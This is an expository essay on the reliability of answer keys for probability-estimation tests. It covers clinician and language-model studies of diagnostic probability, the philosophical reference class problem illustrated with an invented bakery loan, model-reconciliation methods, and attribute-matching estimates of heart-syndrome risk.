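*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, by Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), shows how much an answer key can differ between research teams. They adapted the scenarios for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and took the answers from guidelines. For pneumonia, their key put the probability before the X-ray at 5 percent, one-fifth of the lowest figure in the American key. The physicians' median answer was 20 percent, a fourfold overestimate under the Turkish key but too low under the American one. The adapted patient may have been less ill, but that would not explain why a positive X-ray raised the probability only from 5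 to 6.2 percent in the Turkish key, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2.57.

Another entry in that key looks like a mistake. It gives the probability of COVID-19 as 45 to 56 percent before a PCR test and 0.04 percent after a negative one. A drop that large would require a test that misses fewer than one infection in 2,000. The figure may have been meant as a proportion, which would make the answer 4 percent. The physicians' median answer of 50 percent was too high either way, but the size of their error depends heavily on which reading is right.

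Published rates work much better for the American breast cancer case. The patient is a 45-year-old woman at a yearly visit, with no symptoms and no particular risk factors. Many real women fit that description, and the scenario contains nothing else that a doctor could reasonably weigh. The answer key is 0.2 to 0.3 percent and the median answer was 5 percent, so the respondents were almost certainly wrong, not the key.

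The abstract problem has a definite correct answer. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95 percent. The finding that many practitioners handle probabilities badly therefore doesn't depend on the pneumonia range.

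The journal published a commentary, Manrai's *Physicians, Probabilities, and Populations* (2021), and some months later a letter by Patel and Goodman, *Uncertainty in Medicine* (2021), with a reply from Morgan, Pineles and Korenstein (2021). Elsewhere, the answer key was soon presented as a fact about the patient. In *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, the Lown Institute wrote that after a positive X-ray "at most the likelihood is just 65%" for the 35-year-old smoker. A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, states as a general truth that clinicians overestimate the likelihood of disease before and after testing. It also calls for better evidence on pretest probability, which such answer keys are based on.

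### When the question and the key define the disease differently

In the last of the four American cases, a 65-year-old man visits a doctor about his arthritis. He has noticed that his urine smells foul, but he has no pain or difficulty urinating, and a dipstick test shows a trace of blood. Respondents estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection before a urine culture and after a positive one. Their median estimates were 20 percent before the culture and 80 percent after it, while the answer key lists 0 to 1 percent and 0 to 8.3 percent.

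The answer key depends on how "infection" is defined. Bacteria in the urine of someone without urinary symptoms count as asymptomatic bacteriuria, a condition separate from infection that usually needs no antibiotics. A respondent who takes "infection" to mean that bacteria are present will give a high probability after a positive culture, which is correct under that definition. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the gradual separation of the two conditions may explain some of the high estimates.

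The answer key is a little odd even under its own assumptions. Its upper limit of 8.3 percent comes from multiplying the odds for a 1 percent probability by a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the absence of symptoms rules out an infection by definition, a culture should barely change the probability.

The Istanbul study kept the 0 to 1 percent range for its urinary case, although it describes its infectious-disease patients as having symptoms. If this patient had urinary symptoms, the reason for the low figure no longer applied, and the median answer of 40 percent may have been much closer to the truth than the answer key.

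The same confusion affected an early test of a language model. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, including Manrai and Morgan, gave the American cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, running each prompt 100 times in October 2023. GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results. After positive results, it did better on two cases, about as well on two and worse on the urinary case, where its median estimate was 90 percent. Rodman and colleagues say that the question framed the urinary case as an infection, and that some clinicians, unlike GPT-4, recognised that this was misleading.

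A smaller average error did not always mean a better typical answer. Before the urine culture, the clinicians' median estimate of 20 percent was closer to the answer key than GPT-4's 26 percent, but their average error was larger, at 32.2 points compared with 26.2. Some clinicians gave very high estimates, which raised their average error, while GPT-4's answers stayed close together. The study also compared one model answering repeatedly with 553 clinicians answering once each.

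Rodman and colleagues reported errors in percentage points and also as a percentage of the correct answer. The two measures rank GPT-4's mistakes very differently:

| Question | Key | Average error in points | Average error as a percentage of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the X-ray | 25–42% | 39.5 | 118% |
| Urinary infection, before the culture | 0–1% | 26.2 | 5,240% |
| Breast cancer, before the mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 1.2 | 466% |
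| Breast cancer, after a negative mammogram | below 0.05% | 0.2 | 751% |

The percentages appear to use the middle of each range as the correct answer. For the urinary case, this gives 26.2 ÷ 0.5, or about 52 times the key. If the panel had written 0 to 2 percent instead of 0 to 1, the middle would have doubled and the percentage error would have fallen by about half, with no change in the model's answers. When the key is exactly zero, any error is infinite in percentage terms, and the clinicians received that score on one part of the abstract problem. An average of these percentages over several cases mostly reflects the cases with keys near zero, where the key's relative uncertainty is greatest.

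Measuring errors in percentage points has the opposite weakness, because it can make a large relative error look small. GPT-4's estimate of the chance of breast cancer before the mammogram was about five times too high, but the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. A fivefold overestimate could matter a great deal to someone planning a screening program.

### Newer models against the same kinds of key

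Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the American cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from that year. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), the version published in *Science*, described the panel's literature-based estimates as defining "the ground truth". Overall, o1-preview did only modestly better than GPT-4 on these cases. Its median estimate for the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray was 70 percent. For the urinary case, its median estimate rose from 15 percent before the culture to 90 percent after a positive one.

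It did much better on the heart case, in which a 43-year-old woman has unusual chest pain but no risk factors and a normal heart tracing. The published likelihood ratio for a positive exercise stress test is only 2.03 to 2.65. Applying it to each respondent's own starting point shows where the errors arose:

| Respondent | Median before the test | Median after a positive test | What the published ratio would give |
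|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 10% | 70% | 18–23% |
| GPT-4 | 2.5% | 69% | 5–6% |
| o1-preview | 5% | 11% | 10–12% |
| Key | 1–4.4% | 2–11% | – |

Clinicians and GPT-4 gave the stress test result far too much weight. This holds even if the key's starting range is wrong, as long as the published ratio is about right. The answers had been public since 2021, so they could have been in o1-preview's training data. But o1-preview's answers did not match the pneumonia and urinary keys published alongside them, which makes simple recitation less likely.

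Decision rules have remained popular as answer keys for newer models because a program can generate every possible patient. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) generated every patient for a rule that estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. The rule has seven yes-or-no findings and three bands of heart rate, so there are 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible patients. Without naming the rule, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to classify each patient's risk as low, intermediate or high.

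The rule has sharp cutoffs, like the one for the swollen calf. A patient with a previous clot (3 points), pain in one leg (3) and a heart rate of 94 (3) has 9 points and an intermediate risk. At a heart rate of 95, which scores 5, the total is 11 and the correct answer becomes "high". A model that gives both patients the same risk level will be marked wrong on one of them, although no doctor would expect one extra heartbeat a minute to matter.

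Claude agreed with the rule on 41.7 percent of patients when the description stated whether each finding was present or absent. Agreement rose to 62.6 percent when the description listed only the findings that were present and said the patient had no others. The patients and the answer key were the same in both versions, so the change must come from the model. In 2 to 3 percent of comparisons, Claude also put a patient in a lower category than another patient who had fewer risk factors, which cannot happen under a rule that only adds points.

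The rest of the disagreement is harder to interpret. When asked directly, Claude gave every finding the published number of points, but nobody had told it the cutoff between "intermediate" and "high". Heston and Hwang say that the score is not diagnostic ground truth, and they don't claim that Claude's lower ratings were clinically wrong.

Human scores against a rule can vary widely for similar reasons. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three risk classes from European Society of Cardiology guidance. Their agreement with the key ranged from a kappa of 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93. Five of the eleven models tested matched or exceeded the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52. A clinician who scored 0.93 may judge heart risk better than one who scored 0.15, or may just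 know the guideline better. The scores can't be used to tell which, because the key contains the guideline's classes and not patient outcomes.

### Whose error the gap measures

On the pneumonia case, the clinicians' estimate was 80 percent, GPT-4's was 72 and o1-preview's was 70, while the key's upper limit was 42. The agreement among the three is weak evidence against the key, because language models learn from text that doctors write and may pick up the same tendency to overestimate. Morgan and colleagues add that many of their respondents worked in training or academic settings, where disease is often more common. Some may have given reasonable answers for their own patients.

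Wide disagreement among respondents is firmer evidence that some of them are wrong, because it doesn't depend on the answer key. In the Australian and British survey, answers to each scenario ranged from about 5 to 100 percent, and they can't all be right about the same patient. The spread doesn't show which answers are wrong, though, and answers that agree closely can also be wrong, as GPT-4's were in the urinary case.

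Real outcomes give a clearer result. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the hospital records of 660 patients into text and asked two older open models for the probability of each of three conditions. Physicians had established the diagnoses by reviewing the charts. The models' stated probabilities separated patients with a condition from those without it barely better than chance. A conventional statistical model that used the same measurements did considerably better, so the records contained useful information that the language models had failed to use.

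The woman with the cough is invented, so she has no chart to review. To check whether 25 to 42 percent is a fair answer for her, someone would have to find real adults of about her age with a similar fever, pulse and one-sided chest signs, and count how many had pneumonia.

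## Choosing the reference class

Anyone who wants to count similar cases first has to decide what "similar" means. Every case belongs to many groups, and an outcome may be common in one group and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn described it with the example of a man called John Smith. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, quotes Venn's remark that Smith is an Englishman but also comes from one part of England, lives in one province and has countless other characteristics, many of which affect how long he is likely to live. Venn objected to very narrow classes on practical grounds, because few people share all of Smith's characteristics and an average needs many people.

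Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, proposed the best-known rule in 1949, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is hard to apply because narrower classes contain fewer records, which makes their statistics less reliable.

### Three classes for one bakery

Suppose the bakery that wants a second oven applies to a smaller lender, which has files on 1,000 loans to small firms. These figures are also invented. The last column gives a 95 percent Wilson interval, which is roughly the range of underlying default rates that could easily have produced the observed count. Wilson's method works reasonably well even with few cases.

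| Class | Loans | Defaults | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All small firms | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3.0–5.4% |
| Food businesses with fewer than ten employees | 150 | 12 | 8% | 4.6–13.5% |
| Such food businesses that borrowed to start supplying other firms | 12 | 3 | 25% | 8.9–53.2% |

Each class lies inside the one above it, and the bakery belongs to all three. The third class is the most relevant, because supplying cafés is a new line of business for the owner and may be riskier than running a shop. But it has only 12 loans, so a different outcome on just one of them would have changed the default rate to 17 or 33 percent. The first class gives a much steadier figure, but most of its loans went to firms that have little in common with a bakery. Its narrow interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the class is the wrong one.

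Nested classes can be ordered from broad to narrow, but often classes only overlap. Suppose that 300 of the lender's loans paid for equipment and that 6 of these defaulted, which is 2 percent (interval 0.9 to 4.3 percent). An oven is equipment, so the bakery belongs to this class too. Most of the food businesses borrowed for other purposes, and most equipment loans went to other trades. Only five loans are in both classes. None of the five defaulted, but that is compatible with an underlying default rate as high as 43 percent.

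The designer could assume that the two attributes act independently. Compared with the lender's borrowers as a whole, small food businesses have 2.09 times the odds of default and equipment borrowers have 0.49 times the odds. Multiplying the overall odds by both numbers gives a default rate of 4.1 percent. However, equipment loans may be safe mainly because established manufacturers take most of them, which would make their low default rate a poor guide to bakeries. Five loans are too few to check whether the attributes act independently.

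Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives an older example. If 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, how likely is a Texan philosopher to be a millionaire? Franklin calls this problem unsolved. The choice of class hardly matters when the rates are close, but when they conflict, he considers any estimate that combines them unreliable, even if it happens to be correct.

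Sometimes the counts contain more information than the separate rates. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten spectators are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. His chance of having paid seems to be 1, 90 or 67 percent, depending on the class. Taken literally, however, the counts imply that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, one more than the total, so one payer must belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only person who does. Lenders' files will rarely give such a definite answer, but it takes little time to check what the counts jointly allow.

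### Other meanings of probability

Hájek argues that versions of the reference class problem affect the main alternative definitions of probability, as well as the definition of probability as a frequency. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favorable. The bakery's chance of default is a half if the possible outcomes are default and repayment, but a third if late and prompt repayment count as separate outcomes. On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a certain kind of set-up to produce a result, and somebody has to decide which features of the loan belong to the set-up. On the logical view, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, which depends on what one includes in the evidence and how one describes it.

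The remaining view is that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If the person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, the person doesn't have to choose a reference class. Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't explain why the resulting number should guide anyone's decisions. If beliefs must also fit known frequencies, the person still has to choose between 4, 8 and 25 percent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, in medicine and other individual judgments, treating probabilities as degrees of belief leaves open which objective considerations should constrain them.

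An answer key is clearer if it states the reference class alongside the number, as Hájek's view of probability suggests, but the class may still not determine the number. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* points out that two mortality tables can give different chances of survival for the same description of a man. Similarly, two lenders' files can give different default rates for "food businesses with fewer than ten employees".

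### Rules for picking one class

Reichenbach's rule gives the bakery a different answer depending on what "reliable" means. A designer who requires at least 100 loans gets 8 percent, while one who requires only 10 gets 25 percent. The rule also wastes information, because it ignores any class that falls even slightly short of the minimum. With a minimum of 100, it ignores the three defaults among twelve firms, which are weak evidence that expanding bakeries are risky.

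The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. The 150 food businesses seem to fail this test, because 3 of the 12 that borrowed to supply other firms defaulted (25 percent), compared with 9 of the other 138 (6.5 percent). But a random 12 of the 150 loans would include three or more defaults about 6 percent of the time. A designer who tried 20 unrelated groups of that size would have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one with a rate that high, even if none of the groupings mattered. Roth and Tolbert note that no finite set of records can show that a class meets Salmon's requirement, because the requirement covers every possible division.

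In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) looks for a rule that a court could use. In one example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her risk before the spill look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company prefers to compare her with smokers or women who take hormone supplements. Using every known fact about her would leave her as the only member of the class.

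Cheng treats choosing a reference class as a problem of choosing a statistical model. A model with too many parameters fits random quirks in its original data and predicts new cases badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A class defined by too many attributes has the same weakness, while a very broad class is like a model that is too simple. Statisticians have formulas that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, and Cheng proposes using them to compare the classes the two sides put forward.

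In the lender example, the simplest model uses one default rate for all 1,000 loans. A second model adds a separate rate for small food businesses, and a third also adds one for the 12 expanding food businesses. The usual measure of improved fit is twice the increase in the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes.

| Change to the model | Improvement in fit | Penalty under AIC | Penalty under BIC |
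|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rate for small food businesses | 6.1 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Further separate rate for the 12 expanding ones | 3.6 | 2 | 6.9 |

Under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), each additional rate has to improve the fit by more than 2 points. Both changes do, so the answer for the bakery is 25 percent. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the threshold is the natural logarithm of the number of records, which is 6.9 here. Neither change improves the fit that much, so the answer is 4 percent. Both criteria are standard, but their answers are at opposite ends of the range, and neither is 8 percent.

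Franklin considers AIC a respectable option but says that its theoretical basis is arguably weak and that other approaches are equally credible. Cheng doesn't claim to find the best class, and a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. A test designer has no opposing party, so nobody else limits the list of candidates. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* says that formulas like AIC can't prevent overfitting when someone designs the candidates after seeing the data, or when there are too many candidates because some have no positive reason behind them. If the designer noticed the three defaults before defining a class around them, the 3.6-point improvement is exaggerated.

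Franklin himself suggests choosing attributes rather than whole classes. An attribute is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and adds information that the other attributes don't provide. The ideal class is then all the cases that share the scenario's relevant attributes. Evidence of relevance can come from the data or from prior knowledge. In *United States v. Shonubi*, for example, a court had to estimate how much heroin a smuggler had carried through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody had reason to think that his job affected the amount.

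An attribute can be correlated with the outcome and still be redundant once another attribute is known. Roth and Tolbert describe a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A woman handed her coat check to a black member and told him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform and he did not, so his clothes were enough to show that he was not an attendant.

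Franklin's approach works well unless the ideal class is too small, as it is for the bakery. In that case, the designer has to use broader classes that share only some of the relevant attributes, and these may give different answers.

### Using the narrow and broad classes together

Other proposals keep the evidence from several classes. Wallmann describes one by Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng that compares the classes' intervals. If the narrow class's interval contains the broad class's interval, the designer uses the broad class, because it is more precise and the two do not conflict. If neither interval contains the other, the designer uses the narrow class. For overlapping classes with conflicting intervals, the designer uses the range that covers both intervals, which would be 0.9 to 13.5 percent for food businesses and equipment loans.

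For the three nested classes, the rule gives 8.9 to 53.2 percent, which is too wide to be much use as an answer key. The rule is also unstable, as Wallmann shows with his own examples. If two of the twelve expanding firms had defaulted instead of three, the answer would be 4.7 to 44.8 percent. If only one had defaulted, their interval would contain the interval for all small food businesses, and the answer would be 3.7 to 11.8 percent.

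Wallmann's second objection is that the rule treats every value in an interval as equally plausible. In an example he takes from another critic, 51 percent of the balls a company orders for its urns are red, but for urns from its Taiwan division the figure is somewhere between 1 and 52 percent. The rule gives a ball from a Taiwan urn a 51 percent chance of being red. By that figure a gambler should bet on red, although black is the better bet at nearly every value in the range.

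Paul Thorn proposes using the expected rate in the narrow class, treating that class as a random selection from the broad one. Suppose 25 of 100 soldiers are non-commissioned officers, and the share in a ten-person unit is either 20 or 70 percent. Random groups of ten will rarely be 70 percent non-commissioned officers, so Thorn's method gives that possibility almost no weight and puts a unit member's chance of being one at 20.3 percent. Wallmann replies that people choose groups they expect to differ from the rest, so reference classes aren't random selections. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary much more by education, age and poverty than they would between random groups of the same size.

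Wallmann therefore starts from what he calls a natural distribution, which describes how much rates vary among the subgroups that people actually use. The designer then updates it with the records from the narrow class. The answer stays close to the broad class's rate when there are few records and moves toward the narrow class's own rate as the number of records grows.

A simple way to do this is to add imaginary records. The designer takes the 12 loans and adds 50 pseudo-records with the 8 percent default rate of small food businesses. These contribute 4 defaults, so the total is 7 defaults in 62 records, or 11 percent. This is a form of shrinkage, a method that pulls an uncertain estimate from a small group toward a steadier one. If the narrow class had 1,200 loans and 300 defaults, the same 50 pseudo-records would lower its rate only from 25 to 24 percent. (Strictly, the 12 loans are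 already among the 150 food businesses. Using the 6.5 percent rate of the other 138 for the pseudo-records gives 10 percent.)

The result depends heavily on the number of pseudo-records. It is 17 percent with 10 pseudo-records instead of 50, and 9 percent with 200. The right number of pseudo-records depends on how much the true rates of comparable subgroups differ. If those rates follow a beta distribution, as statisticians usually assume, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the number is *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1. Choosing 50 amounts to assuming that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points around a mean of 8 percent. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the formula gives about 10.

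Wallmann leaves the estimation of natural distributions to further research, but a designer with a lender's files can roughly estimate one by comparing default rates across other subgroups that a loan officer might single out, such as restaurants opening a second site or cafés changing premises. If the rates vary more than chance would explain, the excess gives an estimate of *s*. This method is probably the most useful of the proposals for nested classes, because it uses all the evidence and the designer can check its main assumption. But it needs a broad class to shrink toward, and the bakery's estimate would move in different directions depending on whether that class is food businesses or equipment loans.

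### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone can't settle the probability for one individual, but argue that the problem is easier for someone who makes predictions about many people. That person can use a multicalibrated model, meaning one whose average prediction is close to the observed rate in every class on a chosen list. They say one can always build such a model, and that doing so takes a reasonable amount of data as long as no class on the list is too rare.

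Two multicalibrated models can still disagree about particular borrowers. If they disagree about only one, there may be no way to tell which model is right, but if they disagree about many, we can treat those borrowers as a reference class and count how many defaulted. When one model consistently gives higher probabilities than the other, the two imply different default rates for the group, so the observed rate must differ from at least one of them.

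*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this argument into a procedure. Suppose model A relies mainly on a firm's trade and model B on the purpose of the loan. The procedure first finds all the loans on which their predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, say 5 percentage points. It then separates the loans where A is higher from those where B is higher, since the differences might otherwise cancel out. Suppose A is higher on 200 of the 1,000 loans, with an average prediction of 12 percent against B's 4 percent, and 10 of these 200 firms defaulted. The observed rate is 5 percent, so the procedure lowers A's predictions for these loans by 7 points and then looks for remaining disagreements.

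The correction lowers A's Brier score by the share of loans affected times the square of the change, here 0.2 × 0.07², or about 0.001. Every correction reduces one model's error. Since the error can't fall below zero, the process has to stop, and it stops only when the models disagree on very few cases. Roth and colleagues emphasize that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Two models that ignore the same important fact may agree from the start.

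Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes at most about 34,000 records to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of cases. But that tolerance is loose for loan defaults, since predictions of 4 and 8 percent would count as agreeing. By their formula, agreement to within 1 point on 99 percent of cases would take about 280 times as many records, or more than nine million.

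These are worst-case requirements, and the procedure converges much faster in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on five datasets covering subjects such as credit, income and criminal records. They paired models that had similar error scores but whose predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5 percent of cases. The procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Nearly all disagreements above the tolerance disappeared, and accuracy generally improved.

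Behzad and colleagues kept the tolerance at 20 percentage points throughout, so their results don't show how well the procedure would resolve a choice between 4, 8 and 11 percent. When they reconciled more than two models, the order also affected the final error, which on one dataset was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. Averaging the models' predictions sometimes gave a better score, although reconciliation held up better when the researchers replaced some models with random guesses.

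A test designer can also use real records to choose between two rules for picking a reference class. An invented scenario can't show that either rule is wrong, but each rule also gives a prediction for every real loan. The designer can test them on loans that weren't used to set them up, find the loans on which their predictions differ, and count how many of those defaulted. The rule that predicted the defaults more accurately then supplies the answers for the invented scenarios.

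The method works only to the extent that the scenarios resemble the records. Roth and colleagues note that agreement on 99 percent of the cases in a sampled distribution doesn't guarantee the same rate in a population with a different mix. Designers tend to write unusual scenarios because those are more interesting. Two rules that disagree on 1 percent of real loans might disagree on a fifth of the scenarios if the designer writes many about the kind of borrower that divides the rules, such as a bakery that depends on one large customer.

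Roth and colleagues can't say what the true probability is for a person on whom two reconciled models still disagree. Because there are few such people, they suggest giving each one more attention, for example by referring the case to experts. A designer could do the same with the few scenarios that remain in dispute. The method doesn't help when a test has only one scenario. The lender has only 12 loans that closely resemble the bakery's, and predicting the other 988 more accurately doesn't show whether 25 percent reflects a real risk or bad luck.

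### Fixing the class and testing the alternatives

Since no rule settles every case, a designer should choose the reference class before anyone sees a model's answers, then measure how much depends on the choice. Cheng's litigants pick the classes that help their side. Similarly, a designer who knows that a favored model answered 20 percent for the bakery could easily find good reasons to prefer the 12-loan class.

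Using one rule for the whole test is safer than deciding separately for each scenario, because it gives the designer fewer chances to steer the results. The rule can list the attributes that define a match, with a reason for expecting each one to matter. It should also state the order in which to drop attributes when there are too few matches, the minimum number of records and the shrinkage method. If the designer has already looked at default rates in many subgroups, they should set aside some loans they haven't examined to test the rule.

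The designer then computes each answer under several defensible classes. A class is defensible if the scenario mentions its attributes, if the designer had a reason to choose them before looking at the rates, and if it has enough records to be informative. "All small firms" is hard to defend for the bakery, because a lender would expect food businesses to differ from other firms. That leaves 8 percent from the food businesses, 11 percent after shrinkage and perhaps 25 percent from the 12 closest loans. For a long-established dental practice that wants new chairs, three classes might give 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 percent, so the choice would hardly matter.

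As with any error in the key, how far the key can move without spoiling the test depends on which answers the test has to tell apart. If one model gives a 6 percent chance of default and another gives 15 percent, the first scores better under every candidate key for the dental practice. For the bakery, the first scores better if the key is 8 percent, but the second scores better if it is 11 percent, so the scenario can't rank these two models. It could still show that an answer of 70 percent is too high.

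One remedy is for the answer key to accept any answer from 8 to 25 percent. The range should cover sampling error and the choice of class, not just the spread of accepted figures, as in Morgan and colleagues' pneumonia case. Wide ranges make a test less demanding, and a model that always gives a middling answer will often be marked correct.

The other remedy is to drop the scenario. Most scenarios that fail will be unusual ones with few close records, including many about events with few precedents, so dropping them leaves a test of ordinary cases. A designer who drops many should publish the number and the reasons, because a model may do well on ordinary loans and still misjudge one to a bakery that is about to change its business.

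## Matching a scenario to records and estimating the error

After choosing a rule for the reference class, a designer still has to find the records that fit the scenario and estimate how far the frequency in those records may be from the right answer. The simplest method is exact matching, which counts only records that agree with the scenario on every chosen attribute. Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, used it to estimate the chance that an emergency patient has acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which the blood supply to the heart suddenly falls short.

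### Exact matching in an emergency department

The records covered 14,796 patients at seven hospitals in the United States and one in Indonesia. Patients entered the database when an emergency doctor suspected the syndrome strongly enough to order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Staff recorded 70 variables during the visit, and the researchers kept only patients whose outcome they knew 30 days later. They counted patients as having the syndrome if, within that time, they had a heart attack, had a procedure to open or bypass a heart artery, or died. By this definition, 15.8 percent of the patients had it.

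Almost no two patients have the same values for all 70 variables, so Kline and colleagues shortened the list with a classification tree. The program finds the question that best separates patients who had the syndrome from those who did not, splits the records by the answer and repeats the process within each part. The variables that contribute most to the separation rank highest. Eight variables remained: age, sex, race, sweating, a history of coronary artery disease, chest pain that gets worse when a doctor presses on the chest, and two ECG abnormalities called ST depression and T-wave inversion. Age has four bands (under 35, 35–38, 39–50 and over 50) and each of the others has two values, so there are 4 × 2⁷ = 512 possible profiles.

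The worked example is an invented patient, a 41-year-old African American woman with chest pain. She is not sweating and has no history of coronary disease, pressing on her chest does not bring on the pain, and her ECG shows neither abnormality. The program found 439 patients with the same profile, four of whom had the syndrome, so the answer is 4 ÷ 439, or 0.9 percent.

For 4 cases in 439 records, the 95 percent Wilson interval is about 0.35 to 2.3 percent. Kline and colleagues calculated that further testing isn't worthwhile when the probability is below 2 percent, a threshold that falls inside the interval. If the test question is whether this woman's risk is below 2 percent, the answer is probably "yes", but the records don't rule out "no".

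Before the search, the designer has to turn the scenario's prose into eight values. If the text doesn't mention what happens when a doctor presses on the chest, the designer should leave that attribute out and count patients with either value. *Unknown is not normal* tests whether language models treat missing information as a "no", using cases that leave about a quarter to a third of the inputs undocumented. A designer can easily make the same mistake when coding an answer key.

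### How the matched frequencies held up

Kline and colleagues then tried the method on 7,059 new patients at two hospitals, of whom 8.5 percent had the syndrome. They compared it with an older regression rule, a formula that adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability. They excluded answers based on fewer than 50 matches.

| Estimated probability | Patients, by matching | Had the syndrome | Patients, by regression rule | Had the syndrome |
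|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 1,670 | 1.7% | 244 | 1.6% |
| 2% to below 10% | 2,953 | 6.4% | 1,356 | 4.4% |
| 10–30% | 1,453 | 17.2% | 3,813 | 7.1% |
| Above 30% | 28 | 32.1% | 1,646 | 16.2% |
| Too few matches | 955 | 13.1% | – | – |

With matching, the observed rate always fell inside the estimated band, though the bands are wide. The regression rule's estimates were much too high for most patients. When the researchers compared estimates with observed rates in ten finer groups, neither method's estimates matched closely.

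They also reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the syndrome gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. The area was 0.74 for matching and 0.68 for the regression rule, with widely overlapping intervals (0.65–0.82 and 0.62–0.77). The regression rule uses different variables, and its developers did not design it to rule out the syndrome in very low-risk patients. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore can't show that matching is better than regression in general.

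The last row of the table may matter most to a test designer. The method found too few matches for 13.5 percent of patients, who accounted for 125 of the 601 cases of the syndrome. These patients were sicker than the rest, 7.8 percent of whom had the syndrome. A designer who drops every scenario without enough matches will therefore tend to drop the serious ones. High answers would also be rare in such a test, since only 28 patients got an estimate above 30 percent.

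Two of the researchers worked part-time for the company that sold the matching software, and later studies of the method have some of the same authors. *Prospective Multicenter Study of Quantitative Pretest Probability Assessment* (Mitchell, Garvey and colleagues, 2006) compared matching with doctors' estimates for 1,114 patients. Matching gave 304 patients a probability of 2 percent or less, and one of them had the syndrome within 45 days. The doctors gave 293 patients a probability that low, and two of them had it. Matching therefore did about as well for low-probability patients as the doctors who had seen them.

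Matching did better in a later group of 840 patients with chest pain and breathlessness. For acute coronary syndrome (ACS), *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability* (Kline and Stubblefield, 2013) reported an average estimate of 17 percent from clinicians and 4 percent from matching. The true rate was 2.7 percent, according to *Computer more accurate than clinical gestalt in predicting ACS* (Bishara, 2013). The area under the curve was 0.78 for matching and 0.64 for the clinicians. For blood clots in the lungs, the two were close, at 0.84 and 0.81. NEJM Journal Watch summarized a study of 840 patients, apparently the same ones, in which the software gave 27 percent of them (about 227) less than a 2.5 percent chance of either condition. None of these patients had either diagnosis within 90 days, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7 percent.

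Researchers have also tested whether showing doctors the number changes what they do. In *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients*, Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues (2009) gave a printout to half of 369 patients and their clinicians. With the printout, 9 percent of patients had a high-radiation chest scan that found nothing, compared with 20 percent without it. *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability* (2014) reports a smaller drop in unnecessary radiation, from 33 to 25 percent of patients. According to the grant record on Grantome, this trial used attribute matching, but its doctors also received suggestions about what to do, so the number alone may not explain the result. *The Chest Pain Choice trial* adopted the calculator for a patient decision aid partly because of this kind of evidence. But a number can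 reduce scanning without being accurate, so the trials add little to the case for using matched frequencies as correct answers.

### Why detail defeats exact matching

Matching on eight attributes works with 14,796 records because the attributes form only 512 profiles, an average of 29 records each. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 profiles, an average of 0.014 records each. Averaging 100 records per profile would then require about 105 million patients.

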